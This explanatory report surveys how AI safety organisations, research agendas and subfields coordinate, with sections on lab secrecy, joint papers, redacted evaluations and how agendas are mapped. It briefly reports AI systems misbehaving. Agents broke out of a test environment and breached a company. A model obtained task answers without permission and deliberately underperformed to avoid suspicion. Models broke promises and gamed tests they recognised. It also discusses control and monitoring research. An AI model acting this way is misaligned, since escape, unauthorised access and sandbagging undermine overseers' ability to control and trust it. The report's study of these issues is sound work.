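# Coordination among AI safety labs, research agendas and subfields

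## Who works on AI safety, and how do they keep in touch?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because a system pursues something its makers did not intend or because someone uses it as a weapon. Nobody runs the effort as a whole. The people in it work for competing companies, nonprofits, universities, government offices and policy institutes, and they learn what the others are doing mostly through papers, websites, meetings and friends. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full time on the most serious AI risks at just over a thousand in 2025, and adds that the AI industry is growing faster than the field in both money and staff. Good communication matters in a field this small, because few people are available to make up the loss if two teams unknowingly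 do the same work or each leaves a problem to the other.

### The organisations

Frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. All three have safety teams that test new models, train them to behave as intended and study how they work inside. These teams can examine unreleased models, which outsiders can do only by invitation. Some other developers do far less safety work. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a contractor's record of trying to map the whole field that spring, describes xAI and DeepSeek as having almost no safety staff. Safe Superintelligence, a company with about $3 billion in funding and an estimated 50 employees, had apparently published only a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants.

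Independent nonprofits do much of the work outside the labs. METR and Apollo Research specialise in evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Redwood Research studies how to get useful work out of a model that may be working against its overseers. These groups sometimes work inside the companies they scrutinise. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers then spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating.

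University groups are mostly small, often a professor with some doctoral students and postdocs. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is one of the older ones. Governments have their own technical staff. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models, and the European AI Office oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Governance think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), RAND and the Institute for Law & AI write about laws, standards and treaties. All three reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

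Philanthropists pay for much of the independent work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It granted Redwood about $36.6 million that same month. Newer money comes from the OpenAI Foundation and from founders and employees who hold shares in the labs. TNW concludes that the budget for scrutinising the labs now rises and falls with the labs' value.

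### How many people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most recent headcount with a published method. It estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in technical work and about 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in all. The author listed 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, and 49 non-technical ones. For each, the author checked the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of staff.

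Some of the guesses are shaky. The table lists the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of Chinese institutes, with ten staff, while *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* gives it none. Readers also thought the figures of 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind were too low, and the author conceded that the method leaves out employees who work on safety only some of the time. One reader noticed that the new version had raised the figures for past years throughout, and inferred that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. The author put the rise down partly to a longer list of organisations and partly to a cruder model in which every organisation has had its present size since it opened. That assumption inflates the figures for early years, so the post's growth rate of 21 per cent a year for technical staff is probably too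 low.

Other evidence also points to an undercount. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of conference publications, found 1,282 accepted papers on AI safety in 2025, more than two for every technical researcher in the headcount. Papers in this field usually have several authors, so many of those authors must work at places the headcount did not cover. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 safety researchers in 2026, compared with about 300 people for every other kind of role. Not all of them will find jobs in the field, but 1,100 is still best read as a minimum for 2025, and it is almost certainly too low for the end of 2026. MATS, one of the largest of those fellowships, paid for the 2026 mapping project and owns the data, but had not published the totals when the contractor's notes appeared.

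The "non-technical" half includes campaigners such as PauseAI and an estimated 50 officials at the European AI Office, so well under 500 people do research on governance.

One reader of the 2025 headcount recalled at most 30 people doing research on catastrophic risk from AI in 2015, the year AI researchers met in Puerto Rico with people worried about where the technology was heading. 80,000 Hours estimated that there were still only a few dozen in 2017, and an earlier estimate from the headcount's author was about 400 in 2022. Anthropic and Redwood opened in 2021, and METR, Apollo and the British institute in 2023. Two of the oldest organisations stopped doing technical research in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to advocacy. Thirty people can keep up with one another by talking, but a thousand or more, in over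 a hundred organisations, need other ways to keep in touch.

### What they work on

Technical safety research is work on models themselves that aims to make them behave as intended and to detect when they do not. For example, a researcher might build a lie detector that uses the activity inside a model as it answers.

AI governance research deals with the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. A lawyer can do this research without ever working with a model directly, for example by working out what a company should have to tell a regulator after a serious accident.

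Technical AI governance is technical work that supports governance. Suppose two countries agree to limit the computing power used to train a model. Each will want to check that the other is complying without reading its secrets. FlexHEG, a project mentioned in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, aims to build mechanisms into AI chips that would let the chips' owner prove how they are being used while keeping the details private. The engineering is hard, and it is useful only if someone writes the rule it would enforce.

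AI ethics research concerns fairness, accountability and the present social harms of AI systems. A typical project might audit a hiring program to see whether it rejects more applicants of one race than another. Ethics and safety researchers both study how AI hurts people, but they tend to rely on different evidence. *Whose Safety?* found that safety papers rely on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and the internal workings of models, and seldom on people, audits or systems already in use. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, presents a range of competing voices and ideologies, although outsiders tend to see two opposing sides.

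People use these labels differently. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew its sample of AI safety work from sources including Anthropic, Meta, Redwood, GovAI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, so its use of "AI safety" includes governance. Other writers use the term only for technical work, so it helps to check which meaning a source uses before comparing figures.

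A research agenda is narrower than any of these fields. It is a set of problems and methods that a group pursues together, with a reason to think that solving those problems reduces risk. For AI control, Redwood's speciality, the problem is that a capable model might secretly work against its overseers, and the methods are monitoring, restrictions and tests in which a model plays the saboteur. Researchers pursue it because such safeguards could limit the damage even if every attempt to give the model good aims had failed. Annual reviews of technical safety list dozens of agendas, many of which rest on quite different ideas of what will go wrong.

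### How news travels

Papers are the most durable channel, but they are slow, especially when they go through conference review. Much of the field's discussion therefore happens on LessWrong, an open website for long essays and comments, and on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work where only members can post. Criticism there is quick and public. In a typical example, LessWrong readers noticed that the 2025 headcount listed an organisation twice, disputed its figure for 2015 and pressed for the method. The author responded by correcting the table or explaining the choice. But outsiders seldom read these sites, and academics and officials may not count what appears there as research.

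Much AI safety writing first circulates privately, as shared documents that a few invited people read and annotate. For example, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) began as a list of questions for a strategy summit in October 2026. Chen gathered comments from about five people and posted the result on 26 November, by which time part of it was out of date because Anthropic had sold shares to the public. Many such documents are never published. Some authors have a good reason to withhold them, because true information can be dangerous, for instance if it shows how to get round a safeguard. Researchers call this an information hazard.

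People who work on AI safety also keep in touch through convenings, which are organised meetings, often by invitation, meant to bring separate groups into contact. 80,000 Hours lists The Curve and the alignment workshops run by the nonprofit FAR.AI among the regular events. Some conferences produce a joint text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) went out in draft to every participant, including academics, AI developers, officials and civil society groups, and was revised over several rounds of comments.

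Shared offices also keep researchers in touch day to day. Constellation and LISA, the London Initiative for Safe AI, rent desks to people from many organisations, who hear about each other's projects at lunch. Fellowships such as MATS place newcomers under established researchers, and the newcomers take what they learn to their next job.

People who change employers also take unwritten knowledge with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Staff move between funders too. The OpenAI Foundation hired a senior colleague of Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, to lead its work on disease prevention, and Berger told the news site Semafor that the two organisations compare notes. Funders also act as brokers, connecting groups that would otherwise have little contact. The contractor mapping the field in 2026 kept finding the same people in senior positions at several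 organisations, and learned that many were funders who had taken leadership or advisory roles in the groups they funded.

Most of these channels favour people already in the field. Anyone can read a paper, but getting a desk at Constellation or a place on the list of commenters depends on personal connections, and often on living near San Francisco or London.

### What coordination means, and where it can fail

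People who complain that the field is badly coordinated often mean different things. Suppose two groups are each building a test for whether a model hides its abilities. They communicate if one sends the other its results, collaborate if they build a single test together, and agree if both come to believe that the test measures something real. They coordinate if one changes its own work because of what the other is doing, so that the two achieve more between them. For example, one group might drop its duplicate test and take up a problem that neither had worked on.

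Coordination usually needs some communication. It does not need the other two. Groups that disagree about which method will work can still coordinate, by each pursuing its own favourite and leaving the other alone. Agreement, for its part, can leave everyone's plans exactly as they were. The Singapore document records points of broad consensus about what deserves study, and a laboratory can endorse every line of it without reassigning a single researcher. (A signed agreement between companies is something else again, a tool for making each side's conduct depend on the other's.)

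When coordination fails, some problems attract several teams and others attract none. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to found new safety projects, refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This is weak evidence of how many such problems there are, because a funder looking for founders has every reason to describe the field that way. Still, one would expect such problems in a field where each group picks its own work.

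Coordination may be failing between the AI labs, which know the most about the newest models but compete with each other. A safety team may therefore lack permission to share its findings with its counterpart at another lab. Coordination may also be failing between research agendas. Groups that start from different views of the danger can work for years without testing their assumptions against each other's, and no body has the authority to decide which agendas the field as a whole accepts.

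The third gap is between subfields, both between technical and governance work and between safety and ethics. People in one subfield may not even know that those in another exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, has 34 employees, more than most of the technical nonprofits in the 2025 headcount, and probably spends more than $20 million a year. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, its contractor had never heard of the group before the mapping project and blamed a habit of ignoring the policy side.

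## How much safety research passes between the labs, and what holds it back?

People outside the frontier labs can't tell what share of their safety research the labs publish, because they have no list of the unpublished work. They only occasionally learn that a piece of research has gone unpublished.

Labs make some findings public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither endangers any system now in use.

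Labs share other findings with a few outsiders, under conditions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For the review, Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had cut from the public version, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The rest of the research stays inside the labs. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would publish neither their methods nor the exact dates of the discoveries. This example is imperfect because the companies told the US government about the weaknesses, but a result that a lab has told nobody about leaves no public record to cite.

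The labs also share information privately, including through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders see little of it.

### The complaint that outsiders work in the dark

In January 2023 a researcher complained on the field's forums that secrecy might already have made independent safety research ineffective. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had kept its work private by default for more than four years, and OpenAI had stopped publishing technical details. The researcher expected that if labs withheld new designs and the results of larger training runs, outsiders would study outdated models, and their findings might not hold for current ones. Outsiders would also unknowingly repeat any finished safety work that labs kept private, the researcher argued.

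The researcher thought the first worry had a partial answer. Interpretability researchers could still learn a lot from even small models, and the details of a model's design might not matter much for that work. But the details sometimes do matter, because Anthropic had shown that a fairly minor change to the standard design could make a model's internal workings noticeably easier to read.

The proposed remedy was a private research space where outsiders could read a lab's internal documents and join its discussions without becoming employees. In return, they would sign agreements not to disclose what they read, not to compete with the lab and to accept limits on what they published. The lab would get extra researchers it did not have to pay, though it could not direct them, and would spend little beyond the cost of lawyers and computer systems. Several labs might run the space together. It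 would also suit researchers abroad who could not get an American visa quickly enough to take a job.

An earlier proposal, *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (September 2022), suggested a hub where anyone could submit work but only approved people could read it. These readers would tell contributors when they were repeating someone else's project. The author then discussed the idea with about a dozen people in the field. They thought it might be useful if it were widely adopted, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had, and nobody was keen to be a reader. The author also came to expect that people in large organisations would submit only work they were willing to publish openly, in which case the hub would have lacked the private research it was meant to share.

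The researcher behind the 2023 proposal replied that a single shared space would need no such readers, and could not imagine it going unused when three people had been frustrated enough to write posts about the problem. Three posts are weak evidence of demand, particularly beside a dozen lukewarm replies. A single space also requires more trust, because each lab has to let every member read everything it shares. A company's lawyers might keep anyone who had read a competitor's secrets away from similar work. The researcher also expected few academics and doctoral students to join, because they need to publish.

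Labs have since admitted a few outsiders on terms that resemble the 2023 proposal. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give a team from METR employee-like access. But METR's job is to judge the risks of Anthropic's models, which doesn't include telling outside researchers when Anthropic has already tried the experiment they are working on.

### Papers with authors from rival labs

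Some research is done jointly by staff of different companies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), by staff of Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a side effect of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. It may learn to do what it thinks the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. The two behaviors look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

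To separate them, the team trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of fabricated documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The team then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For a version from earlier in the same run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16 points.

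An outside group could not have done this alone, because the experiment needed saved copies of o3 from partway through training, which OpenAI does not sell. The paper also draws on Anthropic's work, but only what Anthropic had published, such as its account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

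Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) has seven authors, four from Apollo and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. A note under the authors' names attributes the research agenda and the broader judgments to the Apollo authors alone. Apollo seems to have acted as an intermediary, letting employees of two competing labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, work on the same problem without either company having to endorse the other's views or Apollo's.

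These papers show that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes let their staff publish with a competitor's, and that OpenAI will allow an unflattering result to be published. Both facts count against the most pessimistic reading of the 2023 complaint. Still, a lab risks relatively little by exposing the faults of an old model in a state that no customer ever used. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, more than a year before the paper on it, and the copies in the experiment had not gone through safety training.

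The number of joint papers also can't show how much the labs hold back, because outsiders see only the papers that passed whatever approval a company requires, not the drafts it rejected. Labs could produce ten joint papers a year whether they published nine-tenths of their safety findings or one-tenth. The number could even rise while the published share fell, since the safety teams are growing and producing more research.

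There are signs of the duplication predicted in the 2023 complaint. In November, weeks before Apollo's paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) took up the same question using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, a trait spreads to the extent that it is associated with reproductive success, which the paper replaces with reward. In a toy simulation, traits that happened to accompany good answers became more common even though the reward did not depend on them, and the equation closely matched their rise. A trait absent from all the possible answers could not spread.

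The same month, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used an idea from population genetics for a similar purpose. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of a model's attempts, and those attempts score Ā above average, each round of training increases the behaviour's weight by Δθ = κη·π·Ā, where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A behaviour therefore spreads quickly only if it is fairly common and well rewarded. The team could apply this rule to a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning to predict which behaviours would grow.

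Three teams were evidently working on closely related ideas at once, which may have wasted some effort. But the overlap does not prove that they were unaware of one another, and a prediction that holds up in a toy simulation, in small models and in a full training run is more credible than one tested once. All three teams also published, so any ignorance of each other's work lasted months at most. Duplication is more wasteful when outsiders repeat work that a lab finished and never released, but comparing published papers would not reveal it.

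### Why labs hold back

Safety methods are often worth money. A technique that stops a model from gaming its tests also yields working code, which is what customers pay for. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training, grew largely out of safety research and later became the technique behind ChatGPT. Even a result with no commercial use can reveal something that has one. The 2022 proposal for a shared hub describes a hypothetical employee whose company has no interest in a safety finding but still refuses to release it, because it might give away future products. Anthropic has a similar concern in practice, and lists compute and training information among the things it cannot share.

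Findings can also embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two labs in September trying to persuade investors that business was good and governments that their models were not too dangerous, and a paper showing that a model lies under pressure helps with neither. A written record that a company knew of a danger before release could become evidence against it in court. Antitrust law also makes lawyers wary of private exchanges between competitors. But candour can improve a lab's reputation with officials and with the researchers it wants to hire, which may be part of why OpenAI allowed the o3 paper.

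The most public-spirited reason to withhold safety research is that sharing it could cause harm, sometimes in less obvious ways than by enabling misuse. One reader of the 2022 proposal pointed out that future models will probably learn from everything on the internet, including descriptions of the tools meant to catch them. Højmark and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem when they simply told models what the grader and the users wanted, and some models recognised the test and gave the answer that made them look good. Researchers have also worried that a lab might mistake someone's partial solution for a complete one and press ahead too confidently.

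Lack of staff time also limits sharing. An internal finding usually refers to unreleased models and private tools, so someone has to remove those references, rerun parts of the work and answer questions from people who lack the background. The few people who can do this well are the ones a lab most wants doing research. Lack of time may account for more unpublished work than the other reasons do, since a result can go unwritten without anyone deciding to withhold it.

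### Do the labs have more reason to share safety work?

One hopeful argument is that labs should be more willing to share safety research than capability research, because they give up much less by sharing it. Most of the profits from a more capable model go to the company that built it, while most of the harm from an unsafe one falls on other people.

Suppose a lab could share a safety result that a rival would use to reduce the expected harm from the rival's models by H, and that the first lab would have suffered only a fraction s of that harm. By sharing, the first lab would lose C in commercial advantage and use T in staff time. A lab that considered only its own interests would share the result when sH is greater than C + T.

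The argument is right that C is usually smaller for safety research than for capability research. But it starts from the fact that harm falls mostly on others, so s is small too. A lab then gains little when its rival becomes safer, and a modest commercial worry or a busy month is enough to stop it from sharing. s is still above zero, because a disaster at one company could lead to distrust and strict regulation of all of them, and the worst outcomes would harm everyone. The argument therefore gives labs a reason to share safety work more readily than capability work, but it isn't a reason to expect them to share much. If anything, harm to outsiders is a better reason for governments to require disclosure than to expect companies to volunteer it.

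The pattern of publication roughly fits the argument, since the joint papers concern methods, theory and an old model, where C is low. The argument helps least when the same information bears on both safety and capability, as it did in METR's study of Anthropic.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it data on training runs and computing power, scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but with considerable uncertainty.

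Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic left the main conclusions intact but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, which would help anyone planning research for 2027.

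Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The chair of a British House of Commons committee then asked for the basis of the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the material was also "highly commercially sensitive" and that the committee could not have it. White accepted that withholding the material makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called the decision a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

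Helping competitors move faster would cost Anthropic money. It would also make the world less safe on Anthropic's own view of the danger, since its chief executive had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". Either motive would be a reason to make the same cuts, so it is impossible to tell from the cuts which mattered more. Anthropic's refusal of the committee's request does not settle the question either. Members of Parliament do not build AI models, but a parliamentary committee might have published whatever it received, whereas METR had accepted Anthropic's right to redact.

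Secrecy was especially harmful here because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain. Other specialists might have found a better reading. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the general point six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Accountants can vouch for books that the public never sees because they already agree on how to keep them. AI evaluators will struggle to develop comparable standards if the evidence stays private.

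Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, shows what can be lost between a private document and its public version. The public version acknowledged a sizeable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close the number was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's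 early warning threshold.

The episode supports the 2023 complaint's point about outdated models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. Adding Anthropic's internal models made that position untenable. METR's team and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research are among the best-informed people outside the labs, yet METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the rest. Accepting them seems reasonable, because without the right to redact, Anthropic would probably have shown METR much less, and the public would not have learned even the headline figure.

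### The cryptography findings

The joint statement of 5 December, which OpenAI also posted, offers a stronger case for secrecy. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics of the cryptography, so a small software fix will not remove them. Everyone who relies on the affected systems has to move to newer, post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Until then, publishing the method would help attackers more than defenders.

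The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop those models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called on 2 December for national security systems to switch immediately, and that eight technology companies, including both labs, backed the call. The two rivals coordinated on what to withhold, and defenders learned what they had to do without the findings being published.

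Outsiders could not check the December discovery in the way they could test the attacks Anthropic published in July. After the July publication, the cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explained how to test them. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The result on AES is harder to confirm, because even a computer-checked proof needs experts to judge whether it proves the right statement. In December the public had neither code nor proof, and had to rely on statements from the two companies and from governments, including one from the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid after the American agency had briefed the centre.

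Other labs may have lost something too. A safety team at Google DeepMind would want to know whether its own models can find the same weaknesses, and using Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods would be the quickest way to check. The two companies may have shared these methods privately, but they have not announced it.

The secret may not last anyway. Two labs made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, though they have not said whether they found the same flaws. A third could follow, and, as the companies wrote, "American labs are not the only research labs". The secret would then last only until the least cautious discoverer decided to speak, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Holding back the methods therefore mainly allows time for the migration. Once most systems have moved, publishing the methods would be much less risky, although attackers could still decrypt old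 messages they had recorded. The companies have given no date for releasing the methods.

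## Which research agendas are well accepted, and why is it hard to tell?

Reading the AI safety literature does not show which agendas the field accepts, even though most of it is public and labs keep only some of their safety research private. No institution approves or rejects agendas, and people who call one well accepted may be relying on quite different evidence.

Some people call a research agenda well accepted when researchers rate it highly in surveys. Others look at whether funders pay for it, or whether frontier labs use its results on the models they sell. A stricter standard is whether its defenders have answered the critics. An agenda can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. A funder may back an agenda with a low chance of success if the payoff would be huge, and a lab may use a weak method because nothing better is ready in time for a release. An agenda can also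 look uncontroversial only because nobody has bothered to criticize it.

### Sparse coding: well funded and heavily criticised

Interpretability is the study of how models work inside, and sparse coding is one of its most active agendas. As a model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each number helps represent many unrelated things. Sparse coding rewrites an activation x as approximately f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, where each d is a fixed pattern, or feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the text. The coding is "sparse" because nearly all the f's are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept a person can recognise. If one feature tracked deception, an overseer could monitor it while the model worked. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns the features from a large sample of activations.

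Sparse coding is well accepted in the field, judging by money and activity. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue, lists 44 papers and posts on it from a single year, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work on it full time, and gives its funders as "everyone, roughly". Researchers have also rated interpretability highly. It tied with evaluations for first place in the 2024 poll reported in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

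Arb Research lists five critiques of sparse coding. In one, sparse autoencoders could "interpret" even models with random weights. Those models have learned nothing, so some of the meaningful-looking features that autoencoders find in trained models may not reflect anything the models learned. In another paper, autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features, which is a problem if the features are supposed to be a model's real building blocks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks and gave the method lower priority. Some of these critical papers are among the 44 outputs, so the total measures attention more than approval.

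Interpretability tools have had mixed success in practice. *AI in 2025*, an editorial that grew out of the same review, describes that year as the first in which public interpretability tools sometimes worked. One large company was using sparse autoencoders to find personal information in text. When Anthropic altered the activations of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress signs that it knew it was being tested, the model misbehaved in between 1 and 9 per cent of artificial scenarios designed to catch it, up from zero. This result is useful to a safety team, but it falls far short of the original hope of reading off everything a model is thinking.

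Several leading researchers have since adopted less ambitious goals. The review's entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* covers people who apply light tools to concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. They include Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the best-known people in interpretability. Whether they have accepted interpretability or given up on it depends on how broadly one defines the agenda.

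Iterative alignment has almost the opposite profile. It means training a model, looking at what it does wrong, correcting that with more training, and repeating. Most of the industry funds it, and Arb Research puts the staff at more than 500 "in some sense". The 2025 headcount found only about 600 technical safety staff in the whole field, so it must not have counted many of those 500 as safety researchers. *AI in 2025* calls iterative alignment the world's de facto strategy, and adds that everyone admits the techniques are weak individually. In the 2024 poll, researchers rated fine-tuning and similar methods as less promising than interpretability.

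### A map of about seventy agendas

The Shallow Review is the most thorough public attempt to list what technical safety researchers are doing. Its third edition was published in December 2025 and covers the year to the end of that November. According to its *Methodology* page, the team searched arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before or without peer review, for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability". They added everything by about 120 known safety researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong posts about AI and a year of Twitter. A language model filtered more than 3,000 links and suggested a category for each, and the team then reviewed the remaining links by hand. The page gives both 700 and 800 as the number of links kept.

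The team divided roughly 70 agendas among its members, who spent about two hours on each entry. Ten friends in the field read the draft, and the team asked 50 specialists to quickly check the parts they knew best. The result is very useful for newcomers because it gives each agenda's aim, some of the people working on it and the standing objections. It also has a "graveyard" section for defunct agendas.

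It also labels agendas by their assumptions, including a "target case", which is how bad a situation the work is meant to handle. AI control is a worst-case agenda, since it assumes the model is already working against its overseers. Sparse coding is labeled "average case". Researchers who accept the same experimental results could therefore disagree about which agendas are useful. One who expects AI systems to be mostly cooperative might reasonably find control excessive, while one who expects them to be hostile might find average-case work irrelevant.

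Another label records which problems an agenda would help with if it succeeded. The reviewers took 13 problems from a 2023 list by the researcher davidad. On the *Orthodox Problems* page, 29 agendas address the danger that goals learned in training will go wrong in new situations, and 26 address the danger that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors. Only three address the danger that someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first, and none addresses the worry that a plan good enough to prevent catastrophe might be too complex for people to check.

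These counts are easy to over-read. The count of three reflects the review's scope, which excludes policy, where most work on that danger happens. The count of zero might mean that the problem is neglected, or just that few researchers share the picture of the future in which it arises. The team calls the list "noncanonical" and says it belongs to one particular view of the field.

The labels are also guesses by outsiders. Alex Altair, who runs a small theory group, corrected several of them in a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*. Altair rejected one of the problems the reviewers said the group's work could help with. They had also labelled the group's target case "worst-case", and Altair replied that it was "definitely not". The reviewers' estimate that the group had one to ten staff was accurate but not very informative, since the average for the year was two.

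The authors say that they are not specialists in almost any of the subjects, that they used only public information, and that they mostly captured work that was already easy to write up as a paper. They warn readers not to take an omission as strong evidence against anyone. They also found that technical critiques are rather rare and that their coverage of them was probably poor, so a short list of objections may mean only that nobody has looked hard for them. The entries name funders but seldom give amounts, so readers can't tell a large grant from a token one.

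Even the list of agendas depends on who draws it up. The work grouped under an agenda may share a method, an aim or, in the team's phrase, "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The previous edition's main division was between controlling models and understanding them. For 2025 the team instead divided agendas mainly by whether their methods look inside a model. The team also tried having AI regroup the papers from scratch, but was not impressed by the results. An agenda can therefore appear, merge with another or disappear between editions even if no researcher has changed what they work on.

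Most importantly, the review does not rank anything. *AI in 2025* comes closest to a verdict. Its author wanted to give a single number for how much safer or more dangerous AI had become over the year, but could not produce one. If someone who has just read through the year's output cannot say whether the agendas are working as a whole, it is not surprising that nobody can say which of them deserves the credit.

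### What alignment researchers knew about each other in 2024

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research of its own, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. The researchers rated groups of research directions that AE Studio had taken from an early edition of the Shallow Review, and predicted how the community as a whole would rate the same groups.

Evaluations and interpretability ranked highest, followed by methods for training out deception and making a model's goals more robust, and then plans to have AI solve the problem. Theory, such as designs with provable safety, ranked lowest. The respondents predicted this order well.

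If acceptance means popularity with other researchers, that result shows that researchers in 2024 knew which agendas the field accepted.

AE Studio, however, compared the group's average prediction with the group's average opinion. If every respondent had assumed that everyone else agreed with them, the two averages would have matched perfectly, even if nobody knew what their colleagues thought. Other answers make it unlikely that this fully explains the result. In a parallel survey, about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, predicted that their community would rank AI risk as its top cause, when it actually preferred global health and animal welfare. People in these surveys evidently did form beliefs about their colleagues that differed from their own views, and the method could detect when those beliefs were wrong.

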